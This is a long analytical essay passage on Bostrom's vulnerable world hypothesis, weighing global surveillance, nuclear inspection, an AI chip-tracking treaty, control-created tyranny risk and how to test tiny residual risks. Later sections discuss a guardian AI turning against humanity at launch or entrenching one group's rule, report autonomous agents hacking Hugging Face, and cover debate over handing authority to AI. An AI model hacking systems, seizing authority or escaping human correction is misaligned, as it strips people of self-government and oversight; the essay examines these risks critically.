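Rivals would probably resist the rise of such a power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risks of war and of a lasting harmful regime as high if the United States races to gain unilateral control over AI development worldwide. It favours an internationally coordinated halt, for which it rates the risk of war as low and the risk of a lasting harmful regime as medium.

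Whether one uncovered state is unacceptable depends on how much danger lone individuals pose. Suppose a country of 80 million people accounts for 1 per cent of that danger. In the invented example, its share is 10⁻⁷ per year, or 120 expected deaths a year. If somebody has published an easy recipe and lone individuals pose a danger of 0.1 per year, its share is 0.001 per year, or 1.2 million expected deaths a year. Bostrom's language suits the second case. In the first case, other countries should be willing to pay for the state's cooperation, but not to fight a war over it.

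### What the last country costs

If preventing a death is worth $10 million, ending the danger from this country's lone individuals is worth at most $1.2 billion a year, or $15 per person. That amount has to cover the controls and anything the country's government demands for accepting them. Bostrom's wearable tags would cost $11.2 billion a year there, which is far too much, but inspecting a few suppliers might be affordable.

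A country outside the controls can demand more for joining if plotters would move there. If 5 per cent of plotters leave the controlled area, the country's refusal keeps about 6 per cent of the worldwide danger from lone individuals in place, and its agreement is worth up to $7.1 billion a year. If there are ten such countries and plotters need only one haven, the first nine to join reduce the danger only slightly and the last can ask for nearly the whole benefit, so every government has a reason to wait.

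Sanctions also cost the countries that impose them, though a threat of sanctions costs less if it works. Suppose the rest of the world trades $100 billion a year with the holdout and gains 5 per cent of that from the trade. A complete embargo then costs it $5 billion a year, more than four times what the cut is worth if plotters stay put, and the holdout's own people lose too.

Using force against a nuclear-armed holdout could easily add more risk than it removes. In the invented example, each nuclear-armed state has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If an attack doubled that chance for one year, it would add 0.001, which is 10,000 times the yearly danger it was meant to end, so even a complete success would take 10,000 years to offset the added risk. After an easy recipe has spread, the same attack would offset its added risk in one year, not counting the people killed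 in the war. The case for force therefore depends on the world being close to "easy nukes" and on the attack producing reliable controls.

### International nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* sets its regular operating budget at €436.1 million, or about 5 cents a year for each person on Earth, which also pays for work on reactor safety and development. Even so, governments still owed €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total, when the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*.

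Nearly every state has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In 2024 the agency had agreements in force with 190 states, and its inspectors made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. But the agreements differ in how much inspectors can see. A comprehensive safeguards agreement mainly covers the material a state declares, while an Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for undeclared activity. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 137 of the 188 non-nuclear-armed states had both at the end of 2024, 47 had only the comprehensive agreement and 4 had neither.

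Even among the 137, the IAEA concluded for only 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, according to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. For 61 others, it found no sign of diversion but was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. Many countries for which the IAEA hasn't concluded that all material is in peaceful use have hardly any of it, so counting countries exaggerates the gap.

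The nine nuclear-armed states are a much larger gap. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors see only particular facilities and materials in those countries. North Korea left the treaty and is expanding its uranium enrichment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The other five joined as recognized nuclear powers and accept inspection only voluntarily, at selected sites. Inspection therefore covers about 95 per cent of states but almost none of the existing weapons.

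Inspection can still be well worth the money if it prevents a tenth country from getting the bomb. In the invented example, another nuclear-armed state would add about 0.001 per year to the risk, a hundred times the danger from all lone individuals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. Nobody can say how much lower, because alliances and other things also discouraged countries from building bombs.

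The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its detection goals mean that inspectors should normally verify such material every month. Iran has 972 pounds (441 kg) of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's threshold. Inspectors have not been able to verify it since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports a joint statement by four Western governments that puts the gap at about 18 months, or 18 monthly checks. The IAEA can no longer conclude that Iran has not diverted any material. Iran is still a party to the treaty, so a list of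 members would not show this gap.

Iran's case also offers some evidence on the use of force against a holdout without nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, with the stated aim of preventing an Iranian bomb. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) describes how, three months later, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment. This is only weak evidence that the attacks failed, because inspectors had so little access. The strikes left much of the programme in ruins and may have delayed a bomb. But Iran now refuses to discuss renewed monitoring while it is under threat of attack. Russia and China back its position, and both can veto action by the UN Security Council, to which the IAEA's board reported Iran in September. Even if bombing destroys equipment, a government under attack has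 little reason to give inspectors the records and access they need.

A country offered inducements may still accept inspection only on weaker terms. Under a planned deal, the United States would share civil nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, and inspectors could visit only declared sites, at as little as two hours' notice. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* that the deal omits the Additional Protocol and doesn't bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, both possible routes to a bomb. The IAEA's head is satisfied with the inspections, and American lawmakers have yet to approve the deal. A protector that relaxes its rules to recruit one more country lowers *u* but raises *k*, and other members may then ask for the same terms.

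### Tracking AI chips worldwide

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI until it is safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The table gives the deadlines for registering clusters of different sizes.

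| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the banned amount of training | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The deadlines roughly match the training times. Small clusters are harder to find, but they also take longer to become dangerous, so the coalition can leave owners of single chips alone. Controls on pathogens lack this advantage, because a small laboratory might produce a pathogen as deadly as a large laboratory could.

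However, monitoring a high percentage of chips may not be enough. Scher and colleagues stress that the risk depends on the absolute number left unmonitored. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and inspectors tracked 99 per cent, the other 100,000 could together reach the banned amount in under three hours. By the draft's estimate, smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. So many chips in one place would be hard to hide, since satellites can see large data centres and their power lines, but a government could disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter.

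Every country with enough chips has to take part. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They propose export controls and sanctions against holdouts, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. Such attacks could carry the same dangers as force against a nuclear-armed state.

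The draft is also weak on a central point, because the United States and China could each block surprise inspections of their own sites. These inspections require consensus on an executive council that at first consists only of the two countries. Each would therefore rely on its intelligence services to detect violations by the other.

Better algorithms could make the chip limit obsolete. The computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts research, which might involve thousands or tens of thousands of specialists. If the research restrictions failed, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

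Governments are a long way from adopting the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group including American and Chinese experts, have since published options for the two countries to check each other's commitments in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

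*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system that does not need every country to sign. Rival powers would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempted it, and would track chips to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. No one would have to pay the last holdout to join, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war under these sabotage threats as high.

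### Whether countries could agree in time

Many people would dismiss strong global governance as infeasible, and the Cold War is evidence for their view. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and Bostrom estimates that getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

Bostrom thinks that waiting for a danger great enough to make governments cooperate is a shaky basis for civilization's survival. Governments need time to explain an agreement, negotiate it and set up the institutions, and holdouts or domestic opponents can delay it for decades. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Yet the warning might leave only days to act, or come too late if people deny the danger or if explaining it would teach attackers what to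 do.

This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't make early agreement more likely. If the superpowers could not agree to remove a danger they both recognized, they will find it even harder to give up power because of one nobody has seen.

Governments can still shorten the delay without creating a world government. The draft treaty on AI describes a hypothetical sequence in which the United States and China first share information, track chips and develop inspection methods, and only later accept binding limits. Suppose such preparations cut the time needed to reach an agreement from ten years to five. With six years' warning, the agreement would then come a year before the danger arrives instead of four years after. If the warning lasts only days, the preparations won't help unless the controls are already running.

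## Adding the risk that the controls create

Controls that are already running when a danger appears can also do harm of their own. Officials may misuse them, a dictator may inherit them, or a guardian AI may malfunction. A protector has to add this control-created risk to the outside risk, which is the danger it set out to prevent:

total risk = outside risk + control-created risk

Tighter controls lower the outside risk but usually raise the risk that the controls themselves create. The total never reaches zero, because eliminating the last of the outside risk takes very powerful controls, which always have some chance of going wrong. The total is lowest where tightening the controls a little more would add as much risk as it removed.

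The table gives chances in a million per year. It assumes that the four tenfold cuts in the invented example add 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 chances in a million of a lasting tyranny, and that such a tyranny is exactly as bad as the catastrophe. The added risks are also invented.

| Tenfold cuts made | Outside risk | Control-created risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000.1 |
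| 2 | 100 | 1.1 | 101.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 111.1 | 112.1 |

The total risk is lowest after the third cut. The fourth cut puts everyone under surveillance to stop nine-tenths of attacks by lone individuals. It removes 9 × 10⁻⁶ of risk per year but adds 10⁻⁴, so the total rises more than fivefold.

### The break-even point

Surveillance lowers the total risk only if

*q* × *w* < 9 × 10⁻⁶

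where *q* is the yearly chance of tyranny that it adds and *w* is how bad the tyranny is compared with the catastrophe. If the two are equally bad, the break-even point is about 1 in 111,000 per year. If tyranny is a tenth as bad, it is about 1 in 11,000. At the assumed 10⁻⁴ per year, surveillance is worth having only for someone who thinks lasting tyranny is less than 9 per cent as bad as 1.2 billion deaths.

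One way to choose *w* is to count lost years of life. If each of the 1.2 billion victims would have lived another 40 years, the catastrophe destroys 48 billion years of life. If a worldwide tyranny makes each year half as valuable to 8 billion people, the harm is equivalent to losing 4 billion years of life annually, and after 12 years it equals that of the catastrophe.

| How long the tyranny lasts | Badness compared with the catastrophe (*w*) | Break-even chance per year |
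|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0.5 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 12 years | 1 | 1 in 111,000 |
| 120 years | 10 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1,000 years | 83 | 1 in 9.3 million |

These figures leave out anyone the regime kills. They also show why reversibility matters. If people have a 1 in 12 chance each year of removing the regime, it lasts 12 years on average. If their chance is 1 in 1,000, it lasts 1,000 years on average, and surveillance has to be 83 times less likely to cause it for the expected harm to stay the same.

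The break-even point also depends on how much danger surveillance removes. If it also stops nine-tenths of attacks by small cells, the limit on *q* rises tenfold. If somebody has published an easy recipe and lone individuals pose a danger of 0.1 per year, surveillance removes 0.09 per year, and even a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a 12-year tyranny would be worth accepting. Bostrom makes a similar point without numbers, writing that some added risk of totalitarianism might be acceptable in return for a general ability to stop Type-1 threats. His point is right for easy nukes, but it doesn't justify the fourth cut in the invented example.

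### How likely a lasting tyranny is

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a 2008 Econlib post, he quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

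Caplan's figure of 5 per cent covers every route to tyranny, so it isn't an estimate of what surveillance would add. But if surveillance raised that chance to just under 6 per cent, the extra risk would cancel the whole benefit of surveillance in the invented example, even if a thousand years of tyranny were no worse than the catastrophe. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within one percentage point, and Caplan says his answer involves guesswork.

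Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, or about a million a year on average. The surveillance system saves 10,800 lives a year in expectation. If it also led to totalitarian killing at just over 1 per cent of the twentieth century's average rate, it would save no lives on balance. The historical toll counts deaths that happened, whereas the danger from lone individuals is a guess, though the twentieth century may have been exceptionally bad.

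*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this danger somewhat less pressing than the worst ones because it requires several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, through conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. This argument is less reassuring about a regime that takes over a worldwide surveillance system than about one that starts from nothing, because the protector would already have established much of the control the regime needs.

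The economist Robin Hanson doubted that anyone can weigh such scenarios against each other well. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) he cited the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law" and worried that the same applies to policy based on very unlikely, extreme outcomes. Bostrom said almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance because he thought they were already well known. Hanson objected that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should look equally hard for new harms. He also doubted that individuals were becoming more destructive, and had not seen data showing such a trend for any weapon. His doubts therefore apply both to the original risk and to the risk that the controls create, and they favour measures that would be worthwhile even if the estimates were badly wrong.

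### Misuse by officials

Misuse of surveillance powers by staff is the least dramatic of these harms and the best documented. The oversight board that reviewed the NSA's phone records programme found no deliberate abuse of it. But in 2013 the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had intentionally misused its eavesdropping powers. One employee searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on the first day of access. Some cases were discovered only because the employee confessed, so there were probably others.

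In an opinion released in 2023, the court that oversees American foreign intelligence surveillance described an FBI analyst who had searched a database of foreign targets' communications for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough foreign ties to justify a search.

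None of this comes close to tyranny, and 12 known cases in a decade is a small number for an agency as large as the NSA. But the High-tech Panopticon would give far more people much more intimate access. By the earlier figures, reviewing its false alarms would take about 240,000 full-time officers. If 1 in 1,000 of them abused their access each year, there would be 240 cases a year, and many more people would have reason to fear that an officer might be watching them.

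Bostrom proposes dividing control so that the system operates only when several independent parties agree. If five bodies must approve each search, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of approving an abusive one, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 10 billion. But this works only while the bodies stay independent. Like the valves with a shared power supply, they could all fail from a single cause. If one political party has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of gaining control of all five, that risk is far larger than the risk of five separate mistakes.

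Divided control also makes the system less effective. If each of the five bodies wrongly refuses 1 per cent of legitimate requests, together they refuse about 5 per cent. A system can miss at most 10 per cent of attacks and still cut the risk tenfold, so these refusals alone would use up half of that margin.

### Capture by a regime

A government that takes over a working surveillance system can misuse it without having to build one. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities switch on only with a warrant and use lawfully for many years. The cameras would be hard to remove, and might later come under the control of people who used them against the public. A long record of lawful use therefore provides limited reassurance. If the chance of such people taking power is 1 in 200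 each year, the chance over 50 years is 22 per cent.

Bostrom replies that a well-intentioned project, begun in a calm period, might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse project begun in a crisis. For example, a carefully designed system might have a 1 per cent chance of ending in tyranny, and one built in a panic a 10 per cent chance. Building the careful system now would lower the risk if there were otherwise more than a 10 per cent chance of the other being built.

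This argument is good if the careful system's safeguards survive the panic. If a frightened government can remove them, it ends up with the same dangerous system, only sooner. Building early then only adds risk, however likely the panic is. The argument therefore works better for safeguards that are physically hard to remove, such as cameras that cannot transmit without several keys, than for rules that a parliament can quickly repeal.

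Caplan worries less about surveillance than many of its critics do, because he thinks better surveillance would make dissidents easier to find but probably wouldn't make totalitarian rule last longer. Past regimes were already extremely stable while their leaders remained committed, and after Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear. The Soviet and Chinese systems changed mainly because new leaders were unwilling to go on as before. In his view, the greatest threat to a totalitarian regime is a secret sceptic who rises through the ruling party, and telescreens like those in George Orwell's *1984* would do little to expose one.

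This is persuasive about the technology of Orwell's time, but less so about a camera that films everything its wearer reads and types. An AI with 20 years of such recordings could probably identify many secret sceptics before they reached high office. Caplan thinks brain scans or genetic tests might one day do this, and considers such advances dangerous for that reason. A surveillance system that kept no long-term recordings of politicians and officials would be less useful to a dictator and would protect almost as well against lone attackers.

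### Silenced warnings

People who know somebody may be recording them are likely to speak more carefully. Bostrom himself expects that they might become more conventional and less provocative. This makes life duller, and it can also be dangerous, because a society relies on people to point out mistakes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade the Soviet Union. Caplan attributes such failures partly to the concentration of power and partly to fear, since people who warn of a coming disaster risk looking disloyal.

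Caplan warns against taking this argument too far. Totalitarian governments can be very effective once they take a problem seriously. Stalin, for example, developed nuclear weapons remarkably fast. A frightened society might therefore cope fairly well with a danger its leaders had already recognized. It would probably do worse with a newly discovered danger, especially one the government's own laboratories had created, and an unexpected black ball could easily be that kind.

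A slight increase in a large danger can outweigh a big reduction in a small one. If a protector introduces surveillance before it has dealt with states, the danger from states is still 0.009 per year. Increasing that danger by 0.1 per cent adds 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which cancels everything surveillance gains against lone individuals. Bostrom concedes that stronger domestic surveillance might raise the chance of a first strike by a state as easily as lower it. He notes that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their people. The possibility that surveillance makes states more dangerous is a strong reason to reduce the danger from them first.

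### One failure for the whole world

Independent countries did much to end totalitarian rule in the past. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime, and officials in the Soviet Union and China lost confidence in their systems partly because they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, but Caplan argues that it then falls behind its rivals and may become weak enough for them to overthrow.

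A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind and no foreign successes to explain to its citizens, so it could let science stagnate, which might even make it more stable. Stagnation could also prevent people from developing the vaccines and filters that would have made the original surveillance unnecessary. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states would be almost as stable, because citizens of each would see only misery in the others.

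Dividing the world among many governments may shorten tyrannies, but it doesn't make them less common. If 100 equally populous countries each have a 1 per cent chance of becoming totalitarian in a given decade, the expected number of people under new tyrannies is the same as with one world government that has a 1 per cent chance. But in the divided world, a country that becomes totalitarian has 99 neighbours, most of them probably free. If their example or pressure ends the tyranny in 12 years instead of 120, it is a tenth as bad on the earlier measure.

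Bostrom acknowledges that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Such a government could also prevent wars. In the invented example, ending the danger from states would cut the annual risk of catastrophe by 0.009, which is 90 times the assumed 10⁻⁴ chance of tyranny. This benefit far outweighs the risk if the tyranny lasts 12 years. If the tyranny lasts 1,000 years and is 83 times as bad as the catastrophe, the risk cancels almost all of the benefit.

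Caplan's account therefore gives a protector more reason to worry about a single world authority than about surveillance itself. If surveillance does become necessary, separate national systems with mutual inspection would leave larger gaps than a single global system but make permanent tyranny less likely.

### Radicalization

Harsh policing might also create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He fears that more surveillance will lead to creeping totalitarianism, which will radicalize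 more people, and that the added danger will then seem to justify still more surveillance.

His only evidence is a work of fiction and general scholarship on totalitarian ideology, neither of which measures how many people surveillance would radicalize. The effect would also have to be very large to make surveillance useless. A system that stops nine-tenths of attacks by lone individuals leaves a danger of 10⁻⁶ per year. If resentment doubled the number of attackers, the danger would rise to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and only a tenfold increase would cancel the whole benefit. If nobody knows how many attackers it takes, as Bostrom assumes, doubling the residual would raise the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

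Radicalization matters more where the system has no control over the people it angers. These people might live in a country that has refused the tags, or be officers in the system who can switch parts of it off. If the system later collapsed, there would also be more attackers than when it started.

Ćirković accepts that something like the Panopticon could be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough, and he doesn't accuse Bostrom of promoting tyranny. He offers his own proposals mainly as additions to Bostrom's. One is to map possible technologies so that researchers can identify dangerous ones in advance. Another is to deradicalize potential attackers and limit the spread of totalitarian movements. Deradicalization may not remove much risk, but unlike the Panopticon it creates almost none, so even a small benefit would lower the total risk.

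### A guardian AI's own failure rate

A guardian AI might avoid some of these problems, since it would have no reason to spy on a former girlfriend or take bribes. But if it has a chance *f* each year of causing a catastrophe itself, the total annual risk cannot fall below *f*. If *f* is 10⁻⁴, the risk would be ten times as high as it was after the third cut, even if the guardian prevented every other catastrophe, not counting the risk from the earlier controls.

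Much of the danger may come when people switch the guardian on. A guardian might permanently end all outside danger but have a 1 in 100 chance of turning against humanity at launch. The time it takes to make up for that risk depends on how much outside danger there was before the launch.

| Outside risk before launch | If failure is as bad as the catastrophe | If failure kills all 8 billion people |
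|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 per year | 1 year | 6.7 years |
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 10 years | 67 years |
| 1 in 100,000 per year | 1,000 years | 6,700 years |

A protector that has already made three tenfold cuts by other means should not take this gamble, though a desperate world might reasonably do so. The protector would do better to wait while engineers make the guardian safer. If ten years of work halved the chance of failure at launch, waiting would add 10 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.0001, to the risk of catastrophe and remove 0.005.

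A second AI that watches the first would help if the two failed independently. Two copies of the same model probably share the same flaws, and different models trained by similar methods may too. Another danger is that an AI could enforce one group's rule. Caplan argues in his chapter that a leader who never aged would spare a totalitarian regime the problem of succession. Such an AI could do the same, because it would never retire or have to hand power to a reformer.

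Present AI systems give no reason to assume a failure rate near 10⁻⁵. In the summer of 2026, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* connects this and a string of other incidents with growing fears of losing control of AI. In a post of 25 November 2026, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He added that people may be unable to trust an AI's work on alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems do what people intend. These systems are not guardians, and a few incidents can't establish a guardian's failure rate. But if a leading developer doesn't expect its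 AI to build the next one safely without supervision, it is far too early to let an AI police the world.

### The dispute over handing authority to AI

Amodei's post was part of an argument among AI companies about how much power people should ever give to superintelligent systems. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. Their reasoning is that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once statistics show the cars are safer.

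Mills also cited Amodei's remarks. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he has also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

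Leaders of rival companies spoke against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

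Amodei rejected the Axios account as absurd. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished governing the world from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and his views on AI doing those tasks are mixed. He also accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products much like Anthropic's. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting.

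Amodei and Altman both publicly oppose government by AI, and both of their companies automate more and more work. We can't tell from their statements what Anthropic's employees believe in private, and every company involved has a commercial interest in appearing to support human control.

A guardian AI can fall on either side of Amodei's distinction, depending on what it does. Screening DNA orders is a task, and people can correct a bad decision afterwards. Deciding whom the police arrest, which research is too dangerous or when to disarm a country is government, even if the AI's only purpose is to prevent catastrophes. If self-determination must never give way to security, as Amodei writes, a guardian with those powers would be wrong even if it never malfunctioned. Someone who allows trade-offs should still count the loss of self-government as a certain loss, separate from the small chance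 of tyranny. In the invented example, the benefit of guarding against lone individuals is worth at most $15 per person per year, and it has to outweigh that loss.

The comparison with self-driving cars is weak for a guardian with such powers, because its first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. A car that fails can kill several people, but engineers can then study the crash and fix the other cars.

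People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay giving the personal views of Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes a business whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people. If human managers only slow the business down, competition gives them a strong incentive to step aside. A protector could face similar pressure. If an attacker can assemble a weapon in minutes and an officer needs ten minutes to review each alarm, the government will be tempted to let the AI order the arrest itself.

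## Testing whether the target is met and deciding where to stop

A protector that has added up the outside risk and the control-created risk still has to find out whether its measures work. In the invented example, the third tenfold cut should leave a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, and the fourth a risk of 1 in a million. The chance of no catastrophe over the next 50 years is 99.95 per cent if the fourth cut fails completely and 99.995 per cent if it succeeds. Fifty years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that watching everyone had worked.

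### What a clean record can prove

Surgeons have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the 1990s some of them reported long series of keyhole operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that if something hasn't happened in *n* cases, its probability could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, for *n* above 30).

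The rule takes one line of algebra. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* per year, the chance of *n* years without one is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

A value of *p* is hard to believe if it would have made the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. That happens once *pn* exceeds about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The highest believable value of *p* is therefore about 3/*n*.

| Residual risk to confirm, per year | Years without a catastrophe needed |
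|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years without losing 15 per cent of humanity, which puts the upper bound on the annual risk at about 3.7 per cent. That record can't confirm even the starting risk in the invented example. A risk of 1 in 100 every year would still have given a 44 per cent chance of 81 years without a catastrophe.

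Other knowledge can lower the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer, which caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent. The old agent harmed only 0.15 per cent of patients, and if doctors expect the new one to be roughly similar, the bound falls to 0.11 per cent.

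A protector has no old agent to compare with. In one version of the method, earlier knowledge counts as *b* extra trials without an event, and the bound becomes 3/(*n* + *b*). To claim a risk of one in a million after 50 years without an event, the protector would have to count its own analysis as almost three million more such years.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound in later calculations as if it were a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill was 1.8 per cent using the upper bound on the false-positive rate, but 5.3 per cent using the best estimate. An officer who used the upper bound on a surveillance system's false-alarm rate could likewise dismiss an alarm about a real plotter.

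The same mistake would lead the protector to fund too many controls. If the protector treated 3.7 per cent as the actual yearly risk, it would expect 44 million deaths a year. At $10 million each, preventing them would be worth about three and a half times the world's annual output, so almost any control would look cheap.

Testing the parts of a system is much more informative than waiting to see whether the whole system fails. To confirm that a detector flags fewer than one innocent person in a million, engineers need three million checks of innocent people without a false alarm, which one large city could supply in a day. Suppose instead that three checkpoints each stop 300 staged attempts out of 300, so that each probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. If they fail independently, these 900 tests support the same one-in-a-million limit as three million tests of the whole system. But testing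 each checkpoint separately can't confirm that they fail independently.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Analysis has a floor of its own. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable*, an expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe is really giving the chance on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

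P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the protector's safety argument is wrong. The invented example began with a risk of 1 in 100 per year, and if the argument is badly wrong, the risk may still be that high. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. The total risk can't be lower than that, however small the risk calculated in the argument.

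| Risk per year if the argument is sound | Risk per year, allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The fourth tenfold cut, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, lowers the total risk by only 45 per cent. A fifth would lower it by about 8 per cent.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One safety argument for the RHIC collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, far above the argument's upper limit on the risk, which was two in a billion per year.

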